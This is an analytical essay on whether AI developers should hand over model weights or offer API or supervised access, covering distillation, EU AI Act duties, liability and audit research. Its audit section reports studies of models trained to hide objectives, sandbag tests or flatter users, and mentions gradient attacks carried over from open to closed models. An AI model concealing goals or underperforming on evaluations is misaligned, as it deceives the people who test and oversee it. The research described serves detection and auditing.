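Anthropic gave more detail about its attributions in February. It matched internet addresses and request data to the companies, and in DeepSeek's case to individual researchers. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. Anthropic says the contribution is significant, which would be hard for an outsider to check because the companies it accuses also train their own models and employ strong researchers.

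The low cost helps explain why a competitor might try. At three cents per exchange, the price of one CV in the example above, 16 million exchanges would cost $480,000. Programming exchanges are usually much longer, but even at 30 cents each the total would be under $5 million, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. The competitor still needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it.

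Shevlane suggested in 2022 that hosts could prevent such copying by limiting the number of requests per user. This works poorly against someone with many accounts. Anthropic found one reseller of access that controlled more than 20,000 at once, and when Anthropic bans an account, another replaces it.

Hosting still gives the developer some protection. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If MiniMax had held the older model's weights, it could have used that model as it was, or generated as many answers as its chips allowed, without being monitored or banned. It could also have recorded the model's probability for every possible next token, which is better training material than the text alone.

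Distillation weakens the case for secrecy but doesn't remove it. It matters most when a developer is deciding whether to sell its weights to an ordinary business. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation are rival AI developers that got access under false names, and refusing to give weights to a recruitment-software company doesn't stop them. The danger the transfer adds is that the recruitment-software company might resell the model or have it stolen.

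### The public's interest and the seller's

One way to separate the two interests is to ask whether a higher fee would resolve the developer's objection. A payment of $600,000 would make up for losing $600,000 in API revenue. But no fee would resolve the concern that the developer could no longer stop someone from using the model to attack hospitals, because the people at risk don't receive the money.

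Many of the host's powers serve both safety and commercial interests. A developer can use logs to detect an espionage group and to see which products its customers are building. Limits on requests slow down both attackers and competitors. A developer can retire a model to remove a dangerous capability or to push customers towards a more expensive successor. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for offering GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, only through an API.

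Distillation also involves both public safety and commercial interests. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities spread without protection. That is a public concern if the model can help develop biological weapons, for example, but not much of one if it has only learned to summarise contracts better. Anthropic and OpenAI have also lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Such help would protect their sales whether or not the copied abilities were dangerous.

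The public also has some interest in the sellers' revenue, since companies won't spend a billion dollars on a model if they can't earn it back. This is an argument for letting them charge enough, through an API or a licence fee, but it doesn't show that the customer must never hold the weights.

Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of AI developers, who have products to sell and may not be accountable to anyone for their decisions about access. He replies that distributing a model wouldn't give the public that power either, because each recipient could use the model as it liked but would have no say over how others use it. If the CV-screening company received the weights, the applicants it ranks would have no more influence than before. He proposes that the developer keep the weights while governments or independent bodies set rules for access,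 including a minimum level of access for outside researchers who want to examine a model.

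## The case for supervised access, and what EU law now requires

An original developer can give a customer more access than an ordinary API allows without handing over a copy of the model. Supporters of this middle position want the CV-screening company to have the access it needs for its safety duties, and no more. The EU moved in this direction in July 2026, when it added a duty to provide "targeted technical access" to the AI Act. The duty will not apply before December 2027, and the Act doesn't define the term.

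### Between an API and a copy

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) feared that publishing the weights of very capable models could become too dangerous, but wanted to keep some of the benefits of openness. They proposed intermediate arrangements in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. One was the gated download, in which only identified and vetted developers may download the weights.

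A gated download restricts who gets the model but does little to restrict how they use it afterwards. For the CV-screening company, it would amount to a private transfer made after a background check.

With supervised access, the weights stay on machines that the original developer controls, but the company using the model can do more with them. The original developer could keep one version of the model available for as long as the company's tool is on sale, and charge little or nothing for test requests, as Engler suggested in 2023. It could return the model's probability for every possible score, which would show the company when a 6 and a 7 were almost equally likely. It could also record the model's intermediate results for a set of test CVs and send them to the company. For the deepest checks, the company's engineers or an outside auditor could work on the weights in a closed computing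 environment that doesn't let them copy anything out.

The access the company needs depends on what it is trying to find out. To learn whether a career break lowers an applicant's score, it needs its 60,000 test requests and a version of the model that doesn't change during the test. To learn why, it may also need the intermediate results. It doesn't have to keep the weights afterwards in either case. This is the main advantage of supervised access, because the company tests its tool only from time to time, whereas a copy of the weights could leak for as long as it exists.

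The main difficulty with supervised access is that the original developer decides how much access is enough, and it has commercial reasons to allow little. It also has to pay staff to supervise the work. A company looking for an unknown fault can't always say in advance what it will need to examine. Its engineers may have to write a justification and wait before following up an odd result, which they could do the same afternoon if they had a copy of the weights. A law can help with the first problem by requiring the developer to provide access.

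### Transfer as an alternative to cooperation in the Parliament's text

The Commission addressed the subject in one recital of its 2021 draft of the AI Act. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain the law and help courts interpret it, but create no duties by themselves. In this one, the Commission wrote that companies selling pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with providers, the Act's term for companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name.

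The European Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Under a new recital 60f in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, companies that offered a foundation model (the Parliament's term for a general-purpose model) through an API were to cooperate with downstream providers for as long as they provided and supported the service.

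The recital allowed two exceptions. The original developer could either transfer the model, along with extensive information on its data and development, or restrict the service so that the downstream provider could comply with the Act without further support. The Parliament therefore treated transfer as an alternative to continuing cooperation. The CEPS paper had recommended both options less than nine months earlier. The resemblance may not be a coincidence, though the Parliament cited no source for the idea in its amendments.

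The sentence does not make clear whether the condition that the downstream provider must be able to comply without further support applies only to restricted services or also to transfers. If it applied only to restricted services, an original developer could have sent the CV-screening company the files and the documentation, even if nobody there could use them, and then stopped answering its questions.

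The Parliament's text mentioned transfer only in the recitals. Another recital listed "trained parameters resale" among the ways suppliers offered their products, so the Parliament knew of a trade in weights. The articles required the original developer of a foundation model built directly into a high-risk system to supply technical documentation, technical access and other assistance. Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers had to set out the details in a written agreement. A separate article made unfair terms unenforceable if a larger supplier had imposed them on a small company. The law firm Sidley Austin concluded in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* that a company offering an API and a company building on it would both probably count as providers.

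The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept the provisions on a written agreement, technical access and documentation, but left out the article on unfair terms and the recital on transfer. Under the Act, handing over a model does not excuse its original developer from cooperating.

### The documentation that model developers already owe

Article 53 of the Act applies to general-purpose models regardless of how customers use them. The original developer must give companies that intend to build the model into their systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The documentation must include the model's architecture and number of weights, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this requirement, unless the model is one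 of the most capable, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

These duties are already in force. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A developer can comply with Article 53 by stating how many weights its model has, without sharing the weights.

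### Article 25 since July 2026

Article 25 divides responsibility for a high-risk system among the companies behind it. Under paragraph 1, a company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr's CERRE paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses almost the same CV-screening tool. The company that builds it on a general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed that system's purpose, even if it has made no technical change.

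Paragraph 2 then releases the original provider from responsibility for that specific system, but requires it to help the new one. The EU spelled out this duty in an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the help must include, where relevant:

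- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation"

Paragraph 4 covers suppliers whose products a company builds into a high-risk system. The supplier and the company must specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the company needs to comply fully with the Act. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide. This probably mainly clarified an existing duty, because the paragraph already excluded general-purpose models from its exemption for open-source components, and that exclusion would make no sense if the paragraph didn't cover models. The CV-screening company may be able to rely on both paragraphs, since it gives a general system a new purpose and builds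 that system into its own product.

The amendment also made breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An original developer that ignores a customer's request for access will therefore risk a fine once the duties apply.

What the developer must offer is much less clear. A legal briefing also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Article 25 changes were in no institution's negotiating position and first appeared in the final compromise. None of the amending law's 47 recitals explains them. "Targeted" suggests access for a defined purpose, such as checking a CV-scoring tool for bias, and "testing and validation" suggests that the customer should be able to run its own experiments. Free test requests on a frozen version of the model would fit this description well. A complete copy of the weights would also provide the access,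 but the wording doesn't suggest it, and a developer could reasonably object that a full copy is the opposite of targeted access.

The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 25, and the AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. The amendment will have changed little if these documents define technical access as ordinary API access at a discount, but if they include intermediate results and access for auditors, customers will get much of what Engler wanted without receiving the weights.

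### When the duties begin

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For those products, the Commission may also limit the Article 25 duties where other EU product law already gives equivalent protection.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for use by public authorities. If the CV-screening company starts selling its tool in November 2027, it could stay outside the rules for years by leaving the tool's design unchanged. That would be difficult with an API, where a new version of the model may well count as a significant change, but easy with a copy of the weights. A transfer before the deadline could help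 a company avoid the safety duties that are supposed to justify giving it the model.

### How an original developer can opt out

Paragraph 2 doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The CV-screening company would then still become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties, but could not demand documentation or access under that paragraph.

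Original developers may soon have a strong reason to use this option. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) address companies that present their systems as suitable for almost anything. According to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the newsletter datalawgy, such a system's purpose will include high-risk uses unless the company consistently limits or excludes them. If the original developer of a general chatbot says nothing about hiring, it could therefore count as the provider of a high-risk system. The obvious precaution is to exclude hiring, which also ends the developer's duty to help anyone who uses the chatbot for it anyway.

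Under the draft, an original developer can't exclude hiring in its terms of service while marketing the system to recruiters. This would catch a developer that wants the sales without the duties, but it wouldn't help a company whose supplier sincerely prefers to stay out of hiring. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* noted that the date of the final version was unclear.

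Paragraph 4 has no such opt-out. An original developer that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must make a written agreement, whatever its general terms are. The CV-screening company's best argument for access may therefore be that it has built a supplied model into its product, rather than that it has repurposed someone else's system.

### Trade secrets and the limits of access

Article 25 leaves open how far a trade secret can restrict access. Under paragraph 5, the duties in "paragraphs 2 and 3" do not affect the need to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The reference to paragraph 3 is strange, since that paragraph only determines when a product's manufacturer counts as the provider and requires no sharing. Paragraph 5 does not mention paragraph 4, which does require suppliers to share. Their protection comes from the preamble,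 where *Recital 88*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides that they should give the necessary information and access "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets".

The Parliament's 2023 version was more practical. It allowed companies to disclose trade secrets once they had taken specific measures to keep them confidential, and to agree on technical and organisational arrangements for this. The current paragraph 5 gives no procedure. It makes more sense as a limit on the form of access than as a right to refuse it, because the duty to provide technical access would have no effect if an original developer could refuse all access by calling its model a secret. The developer could insist on a confidentiality agreement or on keeping the weights in its own computing environment, but would still have to let the customer test the model.

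Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, offers the most detailed reading so far of what suppliers owe under paragraph 4. He counts model weights, source code and internal documentation among the sensitive technical assets that the duty to share should not compromise. In his view, the supplier must provide at least what the customer needs for compliance and cannot reasonably obtain itself, but may decline requests that are not necessary for a specific legal duty. The customer may ask for more when the model has a greater influence on the risks of the finished product.

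By this standard, the CV-screening company would have a good claim to extensive information, since its tool relies mainly on the model, but a weaker claim to the weights. Schnurr writes that a company can in principle test the performance of its final system independently. If so, the company can't easily show that it needs the weights. To do so, it would have to identify a fault that it is legally required to find and that can be found only with the weights.

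Schnurr proposes that suppliers publish general facts and share more sensitive ones with individual customers under confidentiality agreements. They would give the most sensitive information, such as internal procedures, the sourcing of data and security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted private third party, which would verify it. The same arrangement could work for weights. An auditor would examine the model, and the CV-screening company would receive the results. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 gives no separate legal basis for going through a third party. The two companies could agree to do so in their contract, but a supplier that replaced the customer's access with a report to a regulator would need official guidance to support this.

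This paper is part of a series that "received the support and/or input" of several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE says these companies bear no responsibility for the contents, and Schnurr writes in a personal capacity. Still, Microsoft sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service, so it would benefit from a narrow reading of suppliers' obligations.

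Two of Schnurr's recommendations would narrow the duties considerably. Paragraph 4 would apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning the high-risk system, and suppliers could rule out high-risk use, as they can under paragraph 2, unless they knew about the use and had accepted it. He argues that a company offering a web search service, for example, may not know that someone's hiring tool uses it. That concern is fair for a search service but less convincing for the model at the centre of the tool. If the CV-screening company used the model through a cloud company, its only contract would be with the cloud company, which would have to obtain the information from the original developer.

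Schnurr also goes through the duties of a high-risk provider and lists what a supplier might share for each. This makes it possible to check how much of the list a company could do without if it held the weights:

| Duty of the high-risk provider | What the supplier might share | Would the weights replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Intended purpose, known risks, safeguards, scope of earlier tests | No. These are the original developer's own findings |
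| Check the quality of data | Type and quality of the training data, known gaps, results of bias checks | No. The files contain no training data |
| Ensure accuracy and security | Typical performance, known weaknesses, security patches | Partly. The company can test more, but still needs to hear of weaknesses others find |
| Keep records | Logs from the supplier's servers | Yes. The model runs on the company's machines |
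| Monitor the product and report incidents | Changes to the model, new risks, incidents in other products | Partly. The company controls changes, but can't see other customers' incidents |

Transferring the weights makes only record-keeping fully independent of the supplier. With an API, Schnurr notes, the high-risk provider typically has no access to logs generated at the supplier's end. For most of the other duties, a company that received only the weights would still need the original developer's help. This supports the CEPS paper's insistence on extensive documentation and suggests that the Parliament's idea that transfer could replace cooperation is too optimistic.

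### Responsibility under the AI Act after a transfer

Under the AI Act, both companies have obligations after a transfer, whereas Engler hoped it would leave regulators with one responsible company. The CV-screening company is responsible for its high-risk system whether it uses an API or has its own copy of the model. The original developer remains the provider of the general-purpose model after delivering it, and must still provide the documentation required by Article 53 and the assistance required by Article 25, although the customer will need less assistance once it can run its own tests.

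A customer that trains a general-purpose model further can become the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Suppose the original developer trained its model on 20 trillion tokens, and the CV-screening company fine-tunes it on its 20,000 old applications, at 3,600 tokens each, going through them three times. That makes 216 million tokens. If each token takes as much computation as in the original training, the company has used about 0.001% of the original total. It would need some 30,000 times as much to reach one third.

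The company may not know how much computation the original developer used. If it can't estimate the amount either, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token. For a model that uses 104 billion weights at a time, as Kimi K3 does, the fine-tuning would take

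6 × 104 billion × 216 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

This is still about 1/250 of the lower threshold. Even a company that crossed that threshold would have obligations only for its modification, such as documenting the data it added.

The one-third rule spares small companies a great deal of paperwork, but it depends on how much computation a modification uses, not on how dangerous the modification is. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards with almost no computation, and a company that did this to a transferred model would not become a model provider under the rule. It would still be answerable as the provider of its high-risk system, if it had one, and to the original developer under the contract.

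### Product liability and the manufacturer's control

Regulators enforce the duties in the AI Act, but whether an injured person can claim compensation depends on other laws, including the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

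The directive will do little for rejected job applicants. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't lead to liability by themselves, so an applicant would have to rely mainly on anti-discrimination law. Under the directive, transfer matters more for medical uses, such as when a company builds a tool on another developer's model to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and the tool misses one.

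If the model already confused two drugs when the original developer delivered it, the patient can claim against both companies. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. An indemnity like the one in Meta's Llama licences only determines which company pays in the end. A court would probably treat a file of weights as software, because the customer receives it in order to run it, though the original developer might argue that it is only information, which the directive excludes.

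When a fault appears later, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect results from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the "manufacturer's control". Control covers changes that the manufacturer makes or authorises, as well as the mere ability to supply updates.

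An original developer that hosts the model clearly controls it. If the developer replaces the model behind the API and the new version fails to flag a drug combination that the old one flagged, the developer can't rely on the defence. After a transfer, the customer decides which version to run. If the customer creates the fault by fine-tuning the model without permission, the original developer has a good defence. A customer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer itself.

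Most transfers would be less clear-cut, because customers want the weights partly to fine-tune them. A contract that expressly allows fine-tuning may count as authorising the modification. An original developer that keeps offering corrected versions retains the ability to supply updates, and may be liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. Courts have not yet decided how these rules apply to a delivered model. Until they do, a cautious original developer has some reason to deliver the files once, permit as few changes as possible and promise no further support, which would make it harder for the customer to keep its product safe.

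## What developers can test with the weights, and whether they do

Giving the CV-screening company a copy of the model makes its tool safer only if the copy reveals faults that the company couldn't find, or couldn't afford to find, through an API, and the company looks for them. Researchers have run good experiments on what deeper access adds, and they found that it depends heavily on the kind of fault. There is much less evidence on whether downstream developers test at all, and it isn't encouraging.

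### Which tests need the weights

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the first full argument that requests and answers are not enough to judge a model. They had outside auditors in mind, but a company that builds on someone else's model has the same problem. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the intermediate results of the calculation (called activations) and the freedom to fine-tune. In late 2026, an ordinary API customer could run some of the main kinds of test but not others:

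| Test | What it needs | Possible through an ordinary API? |
|---|---|---|
| Try inputs and compare the outputs | Requests | Yes |
| Compare the probabilities of alternative answers | The model's score for each token | With some models |
| Search for failures with gradients | Weights | No, though failures found on an open model sometimes carry over |
| Read or change activations | Access to the running calculation | No |
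| Fine-tune to bring out hidden abilities | Permission to train the model | With some providers, by their methods |
| Remove parts of the model (pruning) | Weights | No |

Most companies would take testing to mean trying inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is an advantage when testing a hiring tool, because a rejected applicant loses out through the tool's ranking, whatever happens inside the model.

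Casper and colleagues are less satisfied with testing a model only by giving it inputs and checking its answers. Nobody can try every input, so testers try the ones they think of. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still have a bias in its reasoning. A developer that knows the test in advance can also correct the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the fault.

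Probabilities make such tests more precise, but customers can't count on getting them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Providers have a reason to withhold probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

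A gradient measures how much an output would change if each number in the calculation changed slightly. Software that has the weights can compute all these effects together and use them to move step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. Suppose the company worries that some string of words, hidden in a CV in white type, would get any applicant a score of 10. Through an API it would have to guess, but with the weights it could use the gradient to choose which word to change next. The advantage is smaller for text than for images, because a word can't change by a small amount, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some search methods that only send requests to the model are competitive. They add that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient search on an open model and trying the results on the closed one.

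Activations can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from examples. Casper and colleagues describe a hypothetical auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. However many conversations the auditor tries, the next one might show pandering. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander. The same test could rarely rule out gender bias in a hiring tool, because a model that reads a CV with a first name on it almost certainly represents the applicant's gender somewhere. The company would have to find out whether the score depends on it.

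API customers are losing some of their access. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is retiring, organisations that had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model lost the option to do so in May 2026. The remaining customers cannot start new fine-tuning after 6 January 2027, though their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models. OpenAI also plans to close its own testing platform on 30 November 2026 and has directed customers to a separate tool, Promptfoo.

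So Engler was right that some tests are impossible through an API. But Casper and colleagues also describe an interface that would let outsiders run any calculation on a model without copying its weights. In their comparison, every test that works with full access also works through this interface, which prevents only copying. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make one that is flexible, complete and secure. If someone does, a wider range of tests will no longer be a reason to transfer the weights.

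### Auditors with more and less access

In late 2024, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson complained in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* of a general lack of evidence on what different kinds of access add. Several experiments have since provided some.

In the best-known test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams that knew nothing about the aim then investigated the model. Three found it, using interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had only API access, did not.

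This is weaker evidence for handing over weights than it seems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the successful side as having both the weights and the training data, while the team with the API had neither, so the game can't show which of the two made the difference. A company that receives a model's files gets the weights without the training data, a combination the game didn't test.

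*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) separated the levels of access more carefully. A model sandbags when it performs worse in a test than it could. One team prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. Two sandbagged, and the other three were harmless but had distracting quirks. A second team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours examining them, using prompts, transcripts and readings of the activations. It judged one of the five correctly and wrongly concluded that all three harmless models were sandbagging. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly.

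On average, these auditors did worse than random guessing, so even full access to the weights didn't make them reliable. But fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the sandbagging models to their full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging, but a company that just wants the model to do its best doesn't need proof. Taylor and colleagues caution that models which learn to sandbag by themselves may be harder to restore than the ones they built for the game.

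Such games involve only a few teams, so they can't measure success rates. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could repeat each audit 16 times. The study used 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. When it could only chat with the model, it found the habit in 35.5% of attempts.

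The three most successful tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. In one, the audited model continued raw text (58.0% success). In another, it wrote the next message as if it were the user (53.2%), and in the third it completed an answer whose opening words the tool had supplied (51.6%). Tools that read or changed activations did worse than all three. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on those trained most strongly not to confess. A tool that changed activations to make the model more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then confessed to faults they didn't have.

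Sheshadri and colleagues classify their three best tools as black-box because none of the tools uses the model's internals, but an API customer may still be unable to run them. A chat API usually puts each request into a fixed conversation format and decides where the model's turn begins, so a tester can't submit raw text or have the model write the user's messages. Text-completion models accept raw text, but OpenAI scheduled several of its own for shutdown in September and October 2026. A company with the weights can feed the model any text in any format. This freedom may be a much simpler benefit of having the weights than access to activations, although a provider could offer it through an API without revealing anything about the weights.

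The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now old model, and often failed to use the evidence its tools produced. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the support built around a technique, such as a second model that writes the prompts, mattered as much as the technique itself. They think this may become less true as agents improve.

### What activations add, layer by layer

Goyal and colleagues varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the detector together, to see how far one could replace another. In one task, the detector had to recognise lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A score of 0.5 meant guessing and 1 was perfect. Detectors given 3,000 examples but no activations averaged 0.90. With activations from a single layer, they scored 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an API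 that returned one layer's activations would have given the auditor nearly all the benefit.

These detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lies that were not in their training examples. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie, extra access made the detector worse. The scores from familiar lies therefore overstate what a company would gain in practice.

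Access mattered more in a task where the dishonest developer of a small classifier sometimes answered a query with the result for a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guess, however many queries it made. Access to the classifier's raw score improved detection by 0.08 on average, access to the last layer added 0.06, and access to the first layer added another 0.05. A company that runs its own copy avoids this problem because it knows which model produced the answer and from which input.

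Two experiments with a more capable auditor found almost no benefit from weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra small networks that predicted deaths after a brain haemorrhage. They had planted a relationship in some of the networks and trained one on records that left out deaths among older women farmers. When Astra could run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts and identified the farmers as the misjudged group in all six. It did as well with the network's predictions alone as with the network's weights.

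For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the same two researchers trained models on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients and planted flaws in 24 copies. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts using only queries, while a program written for the purpose found all 24. Astra also reported many other problems. The researchers could check 1,089 of these, and 60% failed the check. Most of those that failed were real but very small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model.

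These models take at most a few dozen well-defined inputs, so queries can cover the possibilities fairly well. The largest in the first experiment had 38,401 weights, and Kimi K3 has about 70 million times as many. The results apply more to a scoring formula that the CV-screening company might add to the language model's answers than to the language model itself.

### Finding bias and removing it

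The experiment closest to the CV-screening tool is in Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier researchers had given language models pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, and found that an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, even with the instruction not to discriminate. The differences favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and the models' written reasons gave no sign of this.

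They found this bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as in open models, so finding it required a realistic test but not the weights. However, they could remove it reliably only in the open models. For each layer, they calculated the direction in the activations that separated the two groups. Whenever the model ran, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. The difference in interview rates was then always below 2.5%, and usually below 1%.

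The repair reduced some models' general knowledge, by under 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma 3 models. A cruder version, which set the directions to zero, had left some models unable to give a valid answer. The pruning Engler had in mind carries a similar risk, because removing part of a model can damage abilities unrelated to the fault.

So a hiring company may have more reason to want the weights to correct a model's bias than to detect it. The company could instead remove names from CVs, but Karvonen and Marks found that a mention of Morehouse College, most of whose students are Black, could also bias a model. The original developer could apply the same correction on its own servers, but it would have to agree to do so and to keep the correction working when it updated the model.

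Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) argue in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* that activations are needed for diagnosis too. They removed explicit mentions of gender from loan applications, pushed the model's activations towards "male" or "female", and measured how far its decision moved. They measured a sensitivity to gender of 5% in Llama 3.1 this way, whereas its rate of bad-credit predictions differed by less than 1% when they changed only the stated gender in the text. In a simulated court case, a legal model's conviction rates differed by about 2.5% between two dialects of English, while its sensitivity to race in the activation test was 20%.

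These larger numbers may not measure discrimination, because pushing activations may put a model in a state that no real application would produce. Cyberey and colleagues reply that the results of their ordinary tests moved towards the activation results once the text contained strong indirect signs of gender. The court result is less secure, because the 20% fell to under 5% when they derived the direction for race from a different set of texts. They suggest that this happened because the two directions came from different layers, but a company could hardly base a decision on a figure that varies this much. The method looks most useful as a warning that testers should try more revealing inputs.

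Goyal and colleagues' third task was to measure the gap between two groups' average scores. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. With a large enough detector, more queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is as expected, because the gap depends only on the classifiers' outputs. The CV-screening company should therefore pay for more test CVs before it pays for access to activations.

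### The price of a thorough test

Engler argued that API charges strongly discourage such testing. Suppose the CV-screening company takes 10,000 CVs, makes 8 variants of each, and runs every variant 5 times because the model's answers vary from run to run. The test would require 400,000 requests and, at 2,500 input and 500 output tokens per request, use 1.2 billion tokens.

In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported new prices for two of OpenAI's cheaper models, Luna and Terra. Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.1, then its best generally available model, in September. With these and the prices given earlier for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, one round of testing would cost:

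| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $440 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 | $12 | $4,400 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | $6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $10,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $20,000 |

Caching could cut the bill from $20,000 to about $12,200, leaving aside any extra charge for storing the text. The company sends every variant five times, so up to four fifths of its input could be read from a cache of earlier requests. Anthropic charges only $0.25 per million tokens for such input to Fable 5.1.

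With its own copy of the model, the company pays for computing time instead. The cost of one round is

cost = hourly price of the server × number of tokens / (3,600 × tokens processed per second)

Suppose the company runs Kimi K3 on a rented server with eight B300 chips at $6 per chip per hour, or $48 per hour in total. If the server processes 10,000 tokens per second, the round takes 33 hours and costs $1,600. Both the rental price and the speed are assumptions. At this rental price, renting is cheaper than using Moonshot's API if the server processes more than about 2,700 tokens per second, but matching Luna's $440 would require about 36,000. A company that already rents the server for its product could run the tests at night for almost no extra money.

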